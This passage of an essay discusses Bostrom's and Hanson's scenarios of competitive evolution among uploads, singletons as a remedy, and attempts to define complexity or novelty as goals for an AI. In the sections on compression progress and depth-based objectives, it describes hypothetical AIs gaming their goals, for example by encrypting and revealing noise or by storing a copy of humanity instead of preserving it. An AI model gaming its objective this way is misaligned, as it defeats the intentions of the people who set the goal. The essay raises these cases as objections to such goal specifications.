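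This objection has limits. Some philosophers think we should favour theories on which more observers exist, and by that rule our existence does support the cheerful theory. The filter also stops applying once observers have appeared. People could have lived to see child mortality rise over the past two centuries, so its fall is evidence for the theory, though from a very short period.

Bostrom's second objection is that the conditions that made minds and pleasures useful may not last. This objection would hold even if the rise of intelligent life had been inevitable.

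### The mindless outsourcers

The first scenario starts with uploads, some of whom make many copies of themselves. Researchers then learn to separate a mind into modules, such as arithmetic or language, and to connect modules from different minds. Modules that follow a common standard are compatible with more of the others, so they are more profitable. Before long an upload finds it cheaper to buy arithmetic from a specialist firm than to do her own. Next she hires a language module to put her thoughts into words, and finally an executive module to examine her goals and make her decisions. Some uploads still prefer to do their own thinking, but they are less efficient and are gradually outcompeted.

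None of these purchases looks like a death, but together they might lead to an economy of modules and networks of modules, with nobody conscious in it. Bostrom compared such networks to companies. Most people think a company has no feelings beyond those of the people in it, and they feel no guilt about closing one that is no longer useful to anyone. On a smaller scale, a neurosurgeon who removes the part of a brain that causes epilepsy does that part no wrong. A society made up only of such things would be, in a sense, "uninhabited". Bostrom's concern was that its machines would be unable to feel. He had no objection to machines replacing biological humans.

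This is close to I. J. Good's civilisation of unconscious machines, but Bostrom adds a history in which each step is profitable. Outsourcing would have to be more efficient than keeping a mind in one piece, and Bostrom admits that it might not be. A mathematics module may work well only with a language module built to fit it, in which case minds of roughly human size could remain the best design. The economist Ronald Coase similarly argued in 1937 that firms exist partly because buying everything on the open market has its own costs.

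The most efficient arrangement would also have to lack consciousness. Members of SL4 were already arguing about this when Bostrom sent them the essay in the autumn of 2004. Jeff Medina saw no advantage in removing qualia, the felt qualities of experience, such as how red looks. He pointed out that blind people are not fitter than sighted people. Michael Wilson, who hoped to help build a safe superintelligence, replied on 1 October that human subjectivity is a flaw, caused partly by our limited insight into our own minds. He thought a perfectly rational design would always be more efficient.

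Neither argument settles the matter. Medina's example shows that sight is useful, but as far as anyone knows, a camera can detect red without feeling anything. Wilson said that perfect reasoners would know more than we do about what happens in their own minds, and this knowledge might be a richer kind of experience rather than none. Without a test for consciousness, nobody can say how likely Bostrom's first scenario is.

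### All work and no fun

In the second scenario everyone stays conscious, but life loses most of what makes it worth living. Bostrom lists humour, love, games, art, sex, dancing, conversation, philosophy, literature, discovery, food, friendship, parenting and sport. He saw no good reason to be confident that enjoying such things would always help people leave descendants. The most successful workers of the future might do only repetitive work to improve "the eighth decimal of some economic output measure".

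One reply is that people today have more leisure and more art than their ancestors did, despite plenty of competition. Bostrom answered that we live in an unusual period, because our desires are badly adapted to our circumstances. A man who wanted as many offspring as possible would donate to sperm banks as often as he could, but hardly any men do. Hanson had made the same point in 1997.

If technology and society stopped changing, Bostrom thought, people would probably evolve a direct desire for descendants or a strong dislike of contraception. Culture might raise birth rates sooner. The Hutterites, a Christian sect that opposes birth control, average about nine children per woman. If all the children stayed, the group would multiply by 4.5 each generation. Starting from one person in a million, it would outnumber everyone else within ten generations if everyone else only replaced themselves.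 If half of each generation left, it would take about 17. Bostrom (2009) returned to the example and noted that many Hutterites do leave, but he still concluded that without technological and social change, "Malthus would eventually be vindicated."

Malthus expected population growth to cancel any gain in living standards, but for two centuries the economy has grown faster than the population. This depends on people wanting few children and reproducing slowly. A couple can have about one child a year, and the child takes more than a decade to mature. An upload could copy herself almost instantly, and the copy would be an adult with a profession. Bostrom thought an upload population might double in days or less.

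### Why space would not be enough

Settling other stars would not keep such a population rich. Suppose civilisation expands in all directions at a steady speed. The volume it has reached and the resources in it then grow as *t*³, where *t* is time. If the population doubles every unit of time, it grows as 2ᵗ. Resources per head are therefore proportional to *t*³/2ᵗ, which eventually falls towards zero.

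| Time (*t*) | Resources (*t*³) | Population (2ᵗ) | Resources per head |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 64 | 16 | 4 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 1,024 | 0.98 |
| 20 | 8,000 | 1,048,576 | 0.0076 |
| 30 | 27,000 | about 1.07 billion | 0.000025 |

Resources per head rise eightfold by *t* = 4 but fall below a hundredth of a unit by *t* = 20, so somebody alive at *t* = 4 might reasonably but mistakenly think that Malthus was wrong. Better technology only delays this poverty. If everyone learned to do a thousand times as much with the same resources, people at *t* = 32 would be as poor as they would otherwise have been at *t* = 20, a delay of 12 days at one doubling a day.

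The example assumes that uploads keep copying themselves no matter how poor they become. No population could do this for long, because every mind needs a minimum amount of energy and hardware to run. Once resources per mind fell to that minimum, the population could grow only as fast as its resources did, with nearly everyone living at subsistence.

The example also assumes that nobody enforces a limit on copying. If everyone kept to an agreement to let the population grow no faster than *t*³, resources per head would never fall. But a few people who refused could undo the agreement. If one upload in a thousand copied herself freely and the others never did, her copies would outnumber them after ten doublings. A guaranteed minimum income would make matters worse. Bostrom calculated that any welfare scheme that allowed unlimited copying would quickly go bankrupt.

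The average also doesn't show who is poor. If property is secure, the poor are the copies, while people who don't copy themselves can keep what they have.

### Would music and jokes survive as advertising?

Fun might survive if it had a use. Humans joked, danced and dressed up long before contraception, so the mismatch between our desires and our circumstances can't explain these habits. Biologists explain many of them as costly signals. Only a healthy peacock can grow and carry an enormous tail, so the tail is good evidence of health, and peahens evolved to prefer it. A witty or musical person may likewise be showing off a good brain. Future minds might need to show off their abilities too.

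Bostrom gave three reasons not to count on this. First, much natural display serves to attract mates, which uploads don't need to reproduce. Second, future minds may have more efficient ways to prove their qualities. A bank deciding whether to lend looks at an applicant's accounts and ignores her expensive watch, and an auditor might one day inspect a mind directly. Third, many signals that consume resources have no value in themselves. Kwakiutl chiefs in the American Northwest, for example, competed at potlatch ceremonies by destroying large amounts of their own wealth.

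His point about auditors is probably the strongest of the three, though it may not apply to every quality. For example, letting a mind tell some jokes may be the best way to find out whether it is funny. But a short test would be enough, and employers would have no reason to pay for more jokes after the mind had passed.

### Hanson's happier view

Robin Hanson had described a very similar economy ten years earlier in the Extropians' magazine, and he thought nearly everyone could gain from it. In *If Uploads Come First*, Hanson (1994) gives the example of an upload who works as a contract lawyer and will copy herself whenever the copy's life would be worth living. Suppose it costs 10 units a year to run a mind and 5 to repay the loan for its hardware. If she thinks life is worth living on the bare minimum, she will keep making copies until lawyers' wages fall to about 15. Just a few people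 like her could bring down everyone's wages, and a large share of all contract lawyers might end up being copies of one woman.

The population's values would also change. Lenders would look for capable people willing to work for little, "who value life even when life is hard". Copies who spent money on "frills" that didn't make them more productive would lose out, as would those who made copies recklessly, because in the long run selection would favour whatever brought the best return on investment. Hanson expected uploads to have few children, since copying an adult would cost far less. He also thought they might come to see the end of a short-lived copy as no worse than forgetting a party after drinking too much.

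Hanson was optimistic because total wealth would rise. Ordinary humans would lose their wages, but those who owned shares or land could stop working and still grow richer. He also thought having less wealth each was not bad from the copies' point of view, because their originals had preferred many poorer copies to one richer one, much as parents give up money and leisure to have children. If politicians had to act, he wanted them to tax copying rather than ban it.

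Hanson later expanded the idea into *The Age of Em*, a book about brain emulations, or "ems". He expects ems to displace humans from most jobs, in an economy that might double in size every few weeks. According to Fitch, in *So Here I Am, a Traveler to the Future*, Hanson gave his book less than one chance in a thousand of being completely accurate.

The bioethicist James Hughes called Hanson's 1994 scenario a "dismal, elitist utopia", and the two argued about it by email in 2006. In Hanson and Hughes (2007), *The Hanson-Hughes Debate on "The Crack of a Future Dawn"*, Hughes asked how the scenario differed from "radical Social Darwinism" and called for a basic income and for regulation to slow the change. Hanson replied that he was mainly forecasting. He said that to keep upload wages high, governments would have to prevent most uploads from ever existing, with population controls harsher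 than China's, and that those uploads would be the poorest of all in money terms. Hanson was right that the 1994 paper is mostly a forecast, but Hughes could still object to its recommendation to speed up the technology.

### Where Bostrom and Hanson disagree

Bostrom and Hanson largely agree about what free copying would do to wages and values, and they don't clearly disagree about consciousness. Hanson noted in 1994 that some people would doubt whether uploads feel anything, but he didn't pursue the question. He wrote that his forecast, which is about whole human minds, might no longer apply once people could merge minds or split off parts of them. Bostrom's mindless outsourcers appear at that stage.

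Their main disagreement is about how good life would be at subsistence, and how to weigh quality of life against the number of people. If one world has a billion people whose lives are each worth 100, and another has a trillion whose lives are each worth 1, the second has ten times the total value. But if a subsistence life is worth −1, the second world is a catastrophe. Hanson's remark about the uploads who never get to exist makes most sense if it matters a lot when lives never begin, and if subsistence lives are good. Bostrom said that a world of constant drudgery would be "radically impoverished", even if the workers were conscious.

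Hanson can point out that the copies want to exist. This is better evidence than a parent has about a future child, because the original and the copy have the same mind at the moment of copying. But the evidence gets weaker the longer competition continues, because competition selects people who will *accept* a hard life, whether or not that life is good. Hanson said that someone might even use the equivalent of drugs or torture to make workers more willing, though he opposed this and doubted that it would be necessary.

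The remaining question is whether we have any right to judge our descendants by our own standards. Hanson never argued that whatever values won would be the best ones, but Bostrom suspected that some people believed this without saying so. He asked them to imagine a plague that killed every mammal. The germs would have proved fitter, but nobody would think that made the outcome good.

### Burning the cosmic commons

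Hanson's own work gives a bleaker picture of competition in space. In *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, Hanson (1998) tried to explain why we see no aliens. He imagined colonists spreading between "oases", such as stars. Each colony grows for a time and then launches "seeds" towards other oases. Nobody can enforce a claim to an empty oasis, so it goes to whoever lands there first.

The competitors are lineages of colonies, and what counts at the frontier is average speed. Let *x* be the distance a seed travels and *T* the time from one landing to the next. The lineages that stay in front are those whose behaviour gives the highest possible *x*/*T*, provided that each colony founds at least one more. Hanson writes this condition as

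*G* = *R* / (*C* × *A*) ≥ 1,

where *R* is the resources available for seeds at launch, *C* is the cost of a seed, and *A* is the number of seeds that must set out for one to survive the journey. At the frontier *G* is exactly 1. If colonies there could regularly found more than one successor, some of them could leave a little earlier, pull ahead and still survive.

Suppose the oases are 10 light years apart, seeds fly at half the speed of light, and one in 1,000 arrives. A colony starts with enough resources for one seed and doubles them every ten years, so after 100 years it can launch 1,024 seeds, enough for about one to arrive. With 20 years of flight, each generation takes 120 years, and the frontier moves at about 8.3 per cent of the speed of light. Suppose another lineage uses half of its resources to make its people happy. It has to wait ten more years for one more doubling before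 it launches, which makes it only about 8 per cent slower. But after 12,000 years the first lineage has gone 1,000 light years and the second about 920, and the first has reached every new oasis before the second.

This is why Hanson compared the frontier to a wildfire. The winning lineage turns everything it can use quickly into seeds, nearly all of which die on the way. Colonists who fall behind keep the same priorities, so they try to catch up with the frontier instead of building lasting civilisations. Resources that take a long time to exploit are mostly left alone, like thick tree trunks in a fire. Hanson thought this could explain why we see so much unused matter and starlight, and he allowed that slower waves of colonists might later use what was left.

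Hanson acknowledged that his argument assumes that colonists have different or changeable values, that each colony is free to act on its own, and that the process goes on long enough for selection to take effect. On the Extropians list in March 1998, Wei Dai asked whether the pressure would apply only along the borders between regions, leaving their interiors fairly untouched. Hanson doubted that this would last long, but said someone would have to work out a model to find out.

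*Space races*, a paper from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, raises a more serious objection, which is that Hanson's colonists travel in short hops, giving selection many generations to work on. In the example above, they take 100 generations to travel 1,000 light years. Colonists who could cross 500 light years at a time would need only two, and their original values might last much longer.

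The model also qualifies Hanson's earlier prediction that evolution would make our descendants very patient. These colonists will wait as long as necessary for an investment to pay off, but only if the returns keep up with the frontier.

### Bostrom's case for a singleton

Bostrom called beings who are conscious and enjoy things for their own sake "eudaemonic" agents. He said rivals could outcompete them either by taking their resources and driving them to extinction or by reducing them to a shrinking share of the population. He thought even the second outcome would be a disaster, because the rivals would use up stars that could have supported good lives. But unfeeling robots that made everyone richer could be welcome, since he cared about the total amount of resources in eudaemonic hands.

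Bostrom considered two remedies. The first is to prevent dangerous agents from arising. Careful copying can prevent random errors, as Yudkowsky also argued, but people also change as they learn, grow and exchange modules. Preventing those changes would mean freezing society. Some people alive today would also gladly copy themselves and give up leisure to get ahead, and Bostrom saw no ethical way to remove them.

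The second remedy is to change the economic incentives. A government might, for example, tax outsourcing and subsidise minds that remain whole. Bostrom gave three reasons why free markets wouldn't protect such minds without help. Powerful rivals might rob them, perhaps by getting laws passed that favour the rivals. Some people's values would drift towards pure competitiveness, and perhaps not enough would drift back. And millions of people might want happy beings to exist in the distant future, but each would spend the money on something else because no single contribution would make much difference.

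Taxing fast-growing lineages to subsidise slower ones works only if everyone is subject to the tax. Suppose a country has two lineages of equal size, a mindless one growing at 2 per cent a year and a happy one growing at 1 per cent. A tax and subsidy can shift half a percentage point of growth from the first to the second, so that both grow at 1.5 per cent and neither crowds out the other. But if a neighbouring country that starts at the same size has only the mindless kind and grows at 2 per cent, it will be about 136 times as large after 1,000 years, because selection now acts between countries instead of between lineages. Bostrom concluded that only a singleton, with no outside competitors, could control evolution in the long run.

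Hanson did agree with Bostrom that nobody could take over evolution on a long timescale "short of a unified control over the universe", as he told the Extropians mailing list in 2003. Bostrom had been developing the idea of such unified control, which he called a singleton, on the same list since at least 1998. He wrote that year that a singleton would rule out Hanson's race to the stars because the race was wasteful for everyone. He suggested that a singleton might let people pursue their own goals without being coerced. McCluskey replied that "noncoercive world government" would be a good name for this, and that the phrase probably sounded odd because such a government would be so hard to achieve.

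Bostrom uses the word "singleton" very broadly, which makes his conclusion that *only* a singleton will do less striking. Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, counts a world republic, a dictatorship and a superintelligent machine, but also a moral code that spreads everywhere and enforces itself. His 2004 essay also includes a stable alliance of leading powers. Almost any arrangement that could permanently hold back selection would qualify, so the argument is little help in choosing which one to build. Bostrom admitted that trying to create a singleton might lead to permanent worldwide oppression, and that what to do now was a separate question.

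Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* discusses three things that could stop competition from deciding the future: a world government, strong cooperation between separate powers, and a strong advantage for defenders. The third may offer a way out that doesn't need a singleton. If defending territory takes far fewer resources than attacking it, a community can live as it likes and ignore faster-growing neighbours. That would protect the happy lineage where it already lives, though its neighbours could still take all the unclaimed stars.

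Assadi also gives a historical example of competition producing an outcome that few people would have chosen. Early farmers were more malnourished and had more diseases than hunter-gatherers, but farming fed more people per acre. Farmers therefore tended to win when the two groups fought over land, and nearly everyone ended up farming.

### How SL4 readers reacted

Wilson praised Bostrom's essay and said that it covered much of what he had been trying to tell the list. Another member, Sebastian Hagen, doubted that the lower efficiency of eudaemonic agents would matter. He argued that two civilisations would hardly ever reach superintelligence at the same time, so whichever came first would have a long lead. Wilson answered that the danger came from competition between agents inside one civilisation.

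Hagen also found Bostrom's second scenario rather attractive. He said that turning himself into an "All-Work-And-No-Fun" mind might be among the first things he did after uploading. He couldn't see why love, games or dancing mattered to the value of human life, and he asked what right we had to declare a society worthless when we couldn't understand it. He wanted to find out what had objective moral relevance. Like the young Yudkowsky, he thought he could ignore the possibility that nothing did.

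Wilson asked Hagen what else human life consisted of, and said that sensible reasoners would regard anyone who really held such a view as a "time bomb". He thought Hagen's cheerful attitude was itself a good argument for a singleton, or at least for preventing people from changing themselves in this way without the approval of everyone it might affect. When Hagen worried that Bostrom's measures would make problem-solving less efficient, Wilson replied that things would just take longer, and that there was no need to hurry once competition was under control.

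Wilson didn't adequately answer Hagen's question about judging what we don't understand. He said only that possible futures were competing, so people had to decide which one they wanted. That is true, but it doesn't tell us how to judge an alien society. Bostrom had been more careful and said that the answer might depend on exactly what the strange new beings were like.

In the same message Wilson wrote that he and several others had had their "former libertarian ideals gutted by the realities of posthuman existence". These "realities" were arguments like Bostrom's. They troubled libertarians because the mindless outsourcers could outcompete others without the force and fraud that Max More's principles ruled out. Each upload freely buys a service or makes a copy, and the people who lose earn less. A rule against coercion would not stop this, and it would also forbid Bostrom's tax.

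## Can complexity or novelty be written down as a goal?

Suppose someone accepts that free competition could end in Bostrom's uninhabited economy, but still thinks complexity or novelty is what makes a future good. They might skip the competition and tell a powerful AI to produce as much complexity as it can. The AI would need an exact definition. The Extropians never found units for extropy, but computer scientists can measure complexity in bits or in steps of computation, so we can ask what an AI would do with each measure. (Yudkowsky's claim that human values are complex is a different idea, about how long a full description of them would be.)

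### Bits and steps

The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length of the shortest computer program that produces it and then stops. Switching to a different standard computer changes this length by at most a fixed amount. Logical depth, a second measure introduced by the physicist Charles Bennett, is roughly the time a computer needs to produce the object from a program close to the shortest one.

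The two measures rank three strings of a million binary digits quite differently.

| String | Near-shortest program | Kolmogorov complexity | Logical depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| A million zeros | "Print 0 a million times" | Tiny | Low |
| A million coin flips | "Print the following", then the whole string | About a million bits | Low |
| The first million binary digits of pi | "Calculate pi and print a million digits" | Small | Perhaps higher |

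The coin flips score far higher on the first measure, because there are too few short programs to produce most strings. There are 2¹'⁰⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ strings of a million bits, but fewer than 2⁹⁹⁹'⁹⁸⁰ programs that are more than 20 bits shorter than that, so fewer than one string in a million can be shortened by more than 20 bits.

Bennett (1994) points out in *Complexity in the Universe* that an organised object contains less information than a random sequence of the same length, because the object's parts have to work together. An AI told to maximise Kolmogorov complexity would therefore build as much storage as it could and fill it with random digits. It would have no use for living things, which are too orderly.

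Few people would call the result complex. Aaronson, in *The First Law of Complexodynamics*, explains that "it's random" covers nearly everything worth knowing about a random string. One way to fix the measure is to blur the object first, so that fine-grained noise averages out. Aaronson, Carroll and Ouellette (2014), in *Quantifying the Rise and Fall of Complexity in Closed Systems*, tried this on a simulation of cream mixing into coffee. Entropy only increases as the two mix, but complexity intuitively rises while there are swirls and falls once the mixture is an even brown. The blurred measure is meant to capture that rise and fall. But an AI maximising it could get a very high score by making random patches large enough to survive the blurring.

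### What depth rewards

Bennett's measure handles noise better. Let *P*(*x*) be the probability that a computer running a random program prints *x* and stops, and *P*ₜ(*x*) the probability that it does so within *t* steps. Then *x* is *t*-deep with *b* bits of confidence if

*P*ₜ(*x*) / *P*(*x*) < 2⁻ᵇ.

If *b* is 20, less than a millionth of the probability of getting *x* comes from programs that finish within *t* steps, so *x* very probably has a long history. A string of coin flips is shallow because the program that simply prints it is fast and no much shorter program produces it. A string of zeros is shallow because a short program prints it quickly.

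Pi is harder to classify. Bennett gave its second million digits as an example of something that might be deep, though nobody had proved it. They can't be very deep, since a laptop can calculate a few million digits in seconds.

Depth also obeys what Bennett calls a slow growth law, under which a fast process is very unlikely to turn shallow objects into deep ones. In *What increases when a self-organizing system organizes itself?* (2012), he compares a flask of sterile nutrient with the same flask after someone adds a bacterium. The nutrient won't turn into bacteria by itself in an afternoon, but one bacterium can multiply and fill the flask. Nearly all of the gain in organised complexity comes with that first bacterium rather than with its billions of descendants.

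This fits the intuition that a living planet is an achievement. But Bennett says that a single DNA molecule contains evidence of the biosphere's long history, and he counts dead bodies, books and fossils as complex too. An AI with depth as its goal could therefore keep a few samples of life on Earth and use everything else to run the slowest calculations it could find, whatever they were about.

Nick Szabo, a contributor to *Extropy* magazine, saw the general problem early. His example in *Measuring Complexity* (Szabo, 1994) is the DNA of a California condor, which is deep because evolution took millions of years to sort it from failed designs. A cow's DNA is about as deep. The last condor would be far harder to replace than the billionth cow, but the cow is more use to someone who needs a meal or a jacket. Szabo concluded that depth measures the work that went into producing something, and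 that valuing it for that reason repeats the mistake in Marx's labour theory of value. He thought deep things are often useful because something designed for one purpose tends to be handy for another. Depth is therefore a rough sign of value, but a poor goal to give a maximiser.

### Schmidhuber's reward for discovery

Jürgen Schmidhuber, a German AI researcher, proposed rewarding the *discovery* of order rather than the amount of order. *Driven by Compression Progress* (Schmidhuber, 2008) describes an agent that stores everything it has sensed and keeps trying to compress the record. Whenever it finds a way to store the same record in fewer bits, it gets a reward proportional to the number of bits saved. Discovering Newton's law of gravity would bring a large reward, because a few lines of code can replace many separate observations of falling apples.

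The scheme doesn't reward an agent for seeking out noise. An agent in a dark room soon compresses its experience to almost nothing, and an agent watching static on a screen can't compress it at all. Neither can make further progress, so both look elsewhere for patterns they don't yet know but could learn. Schmidhuber thought this search for learnable patterns explained much of science, art, music and jokes.

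In the paper, Schmidhuber treats curiosity mainly as a means. He grants that most agents have other goals, and argues that understanding the past generally helps them achieve those goals. Yudkowsky writes in *Unforeseen maximum* that Schmidhuber went much further at the 2009 Singularity Summit, proposing gains in compression as the best and most moral goal for an AI.

Yudkowsky replied from the audience that such an AI would instead build devices that pick a secret key, use it to encrypt a long run of zeros or ones, show the AI the encrypted stream and then reveal the key. Before the key arrives, the stream looks like noise, and the AI has to store every bit because it has no practical way to find the short description that already exists. Afterwards, it can replace the whole stream with the key and a short instruction.

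Science would do badly by comparison, judging by Schmidhuber's own figures. He estimated that a lifetime of sensory input comes to about 3 × 10¹⁴ bits, which would fit in half a brain's storage. A theory that compressed a lifetime's experience to nothing would therefore save only that much. A device that encrypted and revealed a billion bits a second would save more in three and a half days, and could then start again with a new key.

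One could try to repair the goal by rewarding only improvements in the AI's general method of compression. Looking for a key and decrypting would then stop earning reward once the AI had learned to do it. But the AI would still have a reason to seek a supply of fresh puzzles that it could solve on schedule, and the goal doesn't require the puzzles to be about the real world. I think this is a decisive objection to compression progress as a final goal. It is a much weaker objection to compression progress as one motive among several, in an agent that also has other goals and would see the devices as a waste of time.

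### Tying depth to humanity

*Proposal*, a LessWrong post, tried to include humanity in its formula. Its author had just heard Bostrom speak at Berkeley and wanted a goal that would stop an all-powerful "supercontroller" from ending human history. The post suggested maximising *D*(*u*/*h*) / *D*(*u*), where *u* describes the universe at some future time and *h* describes humanity now, including its DNA, brains and culture. *D*(*u*) is the depth of the universe, and *D*(*u*/*h*) is its depth when *h* is already given.

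That was backwards. The ratio is close to its maximum of 1 when knowing about humanity saves no time at all, as it would if the AI had wiped out every trace of us. After several attempts to mend the formula in the comments, the author posted a new one in *Depth-based supercontroller objectives, take 2*:

*g*(*u*) = *D*(*u*) − *D*(*u*/*h*).

*g* is the amount of computation saved by starting from humanity. Suppose two futures each have a depth of 1,000. In one, human civilisation continues, and someone who starts from *h* needs 400 more units of computation to reach it, so *D*(*u*/*h*) is 400 and *g* is 600. In the other, self-copying machines have overwritten everything humans made. Knowing about humans doesn't help, so *D*(*u*/*h*) is 1,000 and *g* is zero.

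Commenters raised many objections to the two posts. One pointed out that the original formula gave no reason to prefer a future in which he didn't stub his toe, so he saw no reason to trust its ranking of everything a superintelligence might think of. He also suggested that people might produce the most depth when in pain, because pain makes them think frantically, in which case the AI would torture them. Another imagined humans working as cogs in a giant computer. The author replied that the formula only had to keep humanity in existence and that a good life was a separate problem.

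It probably fails at the easier task too. A commenter on the second post pointed out that the AI could run *h* repeatedly through a scrambling function and fill the universe with the output. Computing the output would be easier for someone who had *h*, but nothing human would be left in it. The author objected that repeating the same output would limit the universe's depth, and the commenter answered that the AI would keep scrambling.

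A high score may take even less effort than that. By the author's earlier rough rule, *D*(*u*/*h*) is always more than *D*(*u*) − *D*(*h*), so *g* can never exceed *D*(*h*), the depth of humanity today. But if the universe contained only a stored copy of *h*, its depth would be *D*(*h*), and producing it from *h* would take almost no work. The score would therefore be about *D*(*h*), the highest possible. If *D*(*h*) is 600, a hard drive holding that copy would score as well as the future in which civilisation continues.

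Another commenter asked why someone who could write down *h* wouldn't simply tell the AI not to let *h* cease to exist. The author thought it would be easier to list everything that might matter about humanity than to work out its essence. That may be right, but the list would help with the simpler instruction just as much, so the depth formula adds very little.

### Novelty that keeps coming

A person who cares about novelty may want the universe to go on producing new kinds of things, rather than to reach any particular state. But "new" is no easier to define than "complex". If it means never seen before, coin flips again score highest, since two runs of a million flips will practically never match.

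*Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress* (Herrmann and Schmidhuber, 2026) describes a dilemma for any reward based on how rarely something has turned up. In a small world, the agent eventually sees everything equally often and learns nothing more. In a large one, almost everything is new, so the reward depends on which things we treat as the same. A biologist who sees two beetles may count them as one species or as two slightly different animals, and someone has to make that kind of choice before a machine can count what is new.

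Researchers in artificial life, who build lifelike systems in software, have worked on this question for decades under the name open-ended evolution. *Characterizing Open-Ended Evolution Through Undecidability Mechanisms in Random Boolean Networks* (2025) defines it as the continuing production of new, adaptive structures with no built-in limit on diversity or complexity, but notes that the definition isn't fully agreed on. The field takes life on Earth as its example. *An Overview of Open-Ended Evolution* (2019) calls nature's inventiveness the feature that most strongly distinguishes living things from non-living ones.

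Tim Taylor distinguishes three kinds of novelty in *Evolutionary Innovations and Where to Find Them* (2018). Exploratory novelty fills in possibilities that a system already had, as when birds evolve a new shape of beak. Expansive novelty opens up possibilities that were out of reach before. Transformational novelty is so different that observers need new concepts to describe it. A system could produce the first kind for a very long time without producing the others.

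There are several ways to measure how open-ended a system is:

- Evolutionary activity statistics, which Mark Bedau and Norman Packard introduced in the 1990s, track how long components such as genes persist. The idea is that a component which lasts is probably doing something useful. If useful new components keep appearing, the system passes what some researchers call the "ALife Test".
- The MODES toolbox of 2019 combines several measures, including novelty and complexity. Some of them make sense only in the program Avida.
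- Compression-based methods estimate complexity from how far a computer can shrink a record of the system.

None of these has become the standard. *On Creativity and Open-Endedness* (2024) notes a lack of agreement on any "gold-standard" measure. *Evolved Open-Endedness in Cultural Evolution* (2022) favours the ALife Test but finds that it doesn't distinguish new activity that builds on earlier inventions from activity that merely reshuffles them. And since every test covers a limited time, none can prove that a system will never stop producing new things.

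### Where Tierra and Avida levelled off

The best-known early attempt to produce open-ended evolution was Tierra, which the biologist Tom Ray created around 1990. Its organisms are short programs that copy themselves, with occasional errors, and compete for processor time. Ray didn't specify what they should evolve into. Some became parasites that used other programs' processor time to reproduce, and some of these parasites could reproduce only in groups.

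Standish, in *Open-Ended Artificial Evolution*, says that Tierra and its successor Avida produce a rich variety of organisms at first but "ultimately peter out". To see whether complexity was growing, he ran Tierra for about six billion instructions and picked 26 representative organisms that behaved differently from one another. He then estimated each program's complexity by changing its instructions and checking whether it still behaved the same way towards the others. Instructions that he could change without effect added nothing to the estimate.

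Programs got much longer during the run, from 80 instructions to as many as 526, but they didn't get more complex. The 80-instruction program at the start had a complexity of about 70 instructions. A 397-instruction program that appeared more than halfway through had a complexity of about 34, so most of it was padding. Standish had given programs processor time in proportion to their length, which removed the usual penalty for being long. He cautioned that the run wasn't especially long and that complexity might take more time to build up.

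Avida's organisms became more complex when its researchers gave them a series of arithmetic tasks and rewarded success with extra processor time. Standish's explanation is that programs quickly use up the possibilities of a simple environment, and harder tasks create new ones. The organisms in both systems competed for processor time throughout, so the difference came from the tasks that people had set in Avida.

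Most artificial evolutionary systems still reach a plateau of this kind, according to *Exploring Flow-Lenia Universes with a Curiosity-driven AI Scientist* (2025), which describes a search through simulated worlds for interesting ecosystems.

Life on Earth has kept going for about four billion years, which is the best evidence that evolution can stay inventive. But it is only one case, and Standish shares Bostrom's worry that observers see only the successes.

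### Evolution with language models

Ray's programs changed through random copying errors, most of which were useless. Researchers now often use large language models to propose the changes, because suggestions from a model trained on a lot of code are far more likely to be useful. They hope such systems will get past the old plateaus.

Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues tried this in *Digital Red Queen* (2026) with Core War, a programming game from 1984. Players write small programs called warriors, which share a memory of about 8,000 cells and try to crash one another. Because the memory doesn't distinguish instructions from data, a warrior can overwrite its rivals' code or its own. The researchers started with one warrior and had a language model evolve a second that could beat it. In each later round, the model evolved a new warrior to beat all the previous champions at once.

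The name "Red Queen" comes from the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who has to run as fast as she can to stay in the same place. Biologists use it for coevolution, in which species must keep adapting because their rivals, prey and parasites do too. Coevolution is the best reason to expect competition to keep producing novelty, because every new defence makes a new kind of attack worthwhile.

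Against a single opponent, the system produced specialists. Together they beat or drew with 283 of 294 warriors written by humans, but a typical one could beat only about 28 per cent of them. Over more rounds, the champions became better all-rounders. Champions from separate runs, each started from scratch, also tended to behave more alike in later rounds, as if all of them were approaching one general-purpose strategy. Kumar and colleagues compare this to insects and mammals evolving eyes independently.

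So the arms race made the warriors more capable but seems to have been making them more alike. This may be partly because old champions stay in the game. The newest one is half of the opposition in round 2 but only a twentieth in round 20, so the challenge changes less and less. Core War is also a small world compared with an economy or a biosphere. Still, the result should discourage anyone who expects rivalry to lead to ever more variety.

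Herrmann and Schmidhuber address the related problem of how a self-improving AI should choose what to learn from next. Language models trained repeatedly on their own unfiltered output get worse, so the AI needs to pick out material that is both new and learnable. The original compression reward can't guide this choice because the AI receives it only after learning, so they propose estimating future progress from past progress. They prove that the chance of another breakthrough falls exponentially with the time since the last one, and they found the same trend in experiments on three very simple kinds of computer. An AI following this rule would tend to drop a line of inquiry that had not produced a breakthrough for a while, which is sensible on average but would sometimes mean giving up just before a late discovery.

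Some researchers use a language model to judge what is interesting, since it has learned from a great deal of human opinion about that. Herrmann and Schmidhuber accept that this works in practice, but doubt that it will work in fields people haven't explored, because the model in effect predicts what a human would want to learn next. That could be an advantage for someone who wants novelty that humans would appreciate, but it also makes the goal depend on human values again.

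They are just as doubtful that competition avoids the problem. Agents that compete with or try to impress each other still have to judge which efforts are promising, so they think using many agents only divides that judgement among the group.

### Does competition keep novelty coming?

Competitors can keep adapting to each other forever without producing anything new. In rock-paper-scissors, a population of rock players gives way to paper, then to scissors, then to rock again. Kumar and colleagues kept old champions in the competition partly to prevent such cycles, so even their arms race needed a rule that doesn't exist in nature.

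Competition can also remove variety. In the 1930s the Russian biologist Georgy Gause grew two species of *Paramecium*, a single-celled organism, in the same tubes with the same food. One species always drove out the other. Ecologists call this competitive exclusion. Two species that depend on the same limited resource in the same way can't both last. But when Gause paired the losing species with a third, which fed in a different part of the tube, both survived. An ecosystem can hold many species because there are many ways to get food and other resources in it.

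Harris's self-designing programs and the AI agents that had to pay for every word mostly lost their variety in a similar way. In both cases there was one way to win, and once a program or agent had found it, variety no longer helped. If a winner can also stop newcomers from getting started, even coevolution ends, because the winner has no competitors left to adapt to.

Kumar and colleagues preserved variety within each round by sorting warriors by how many processes they started and how much memory they used, and letting each warrior compete only with others of the same sort. An unusual design survived if it was the best of its kind, even if it would have lost to the overall champion. Many such designs were poor fighters but useful starting points for better ones. The method works because the researchers chose in advance which differences to protect.

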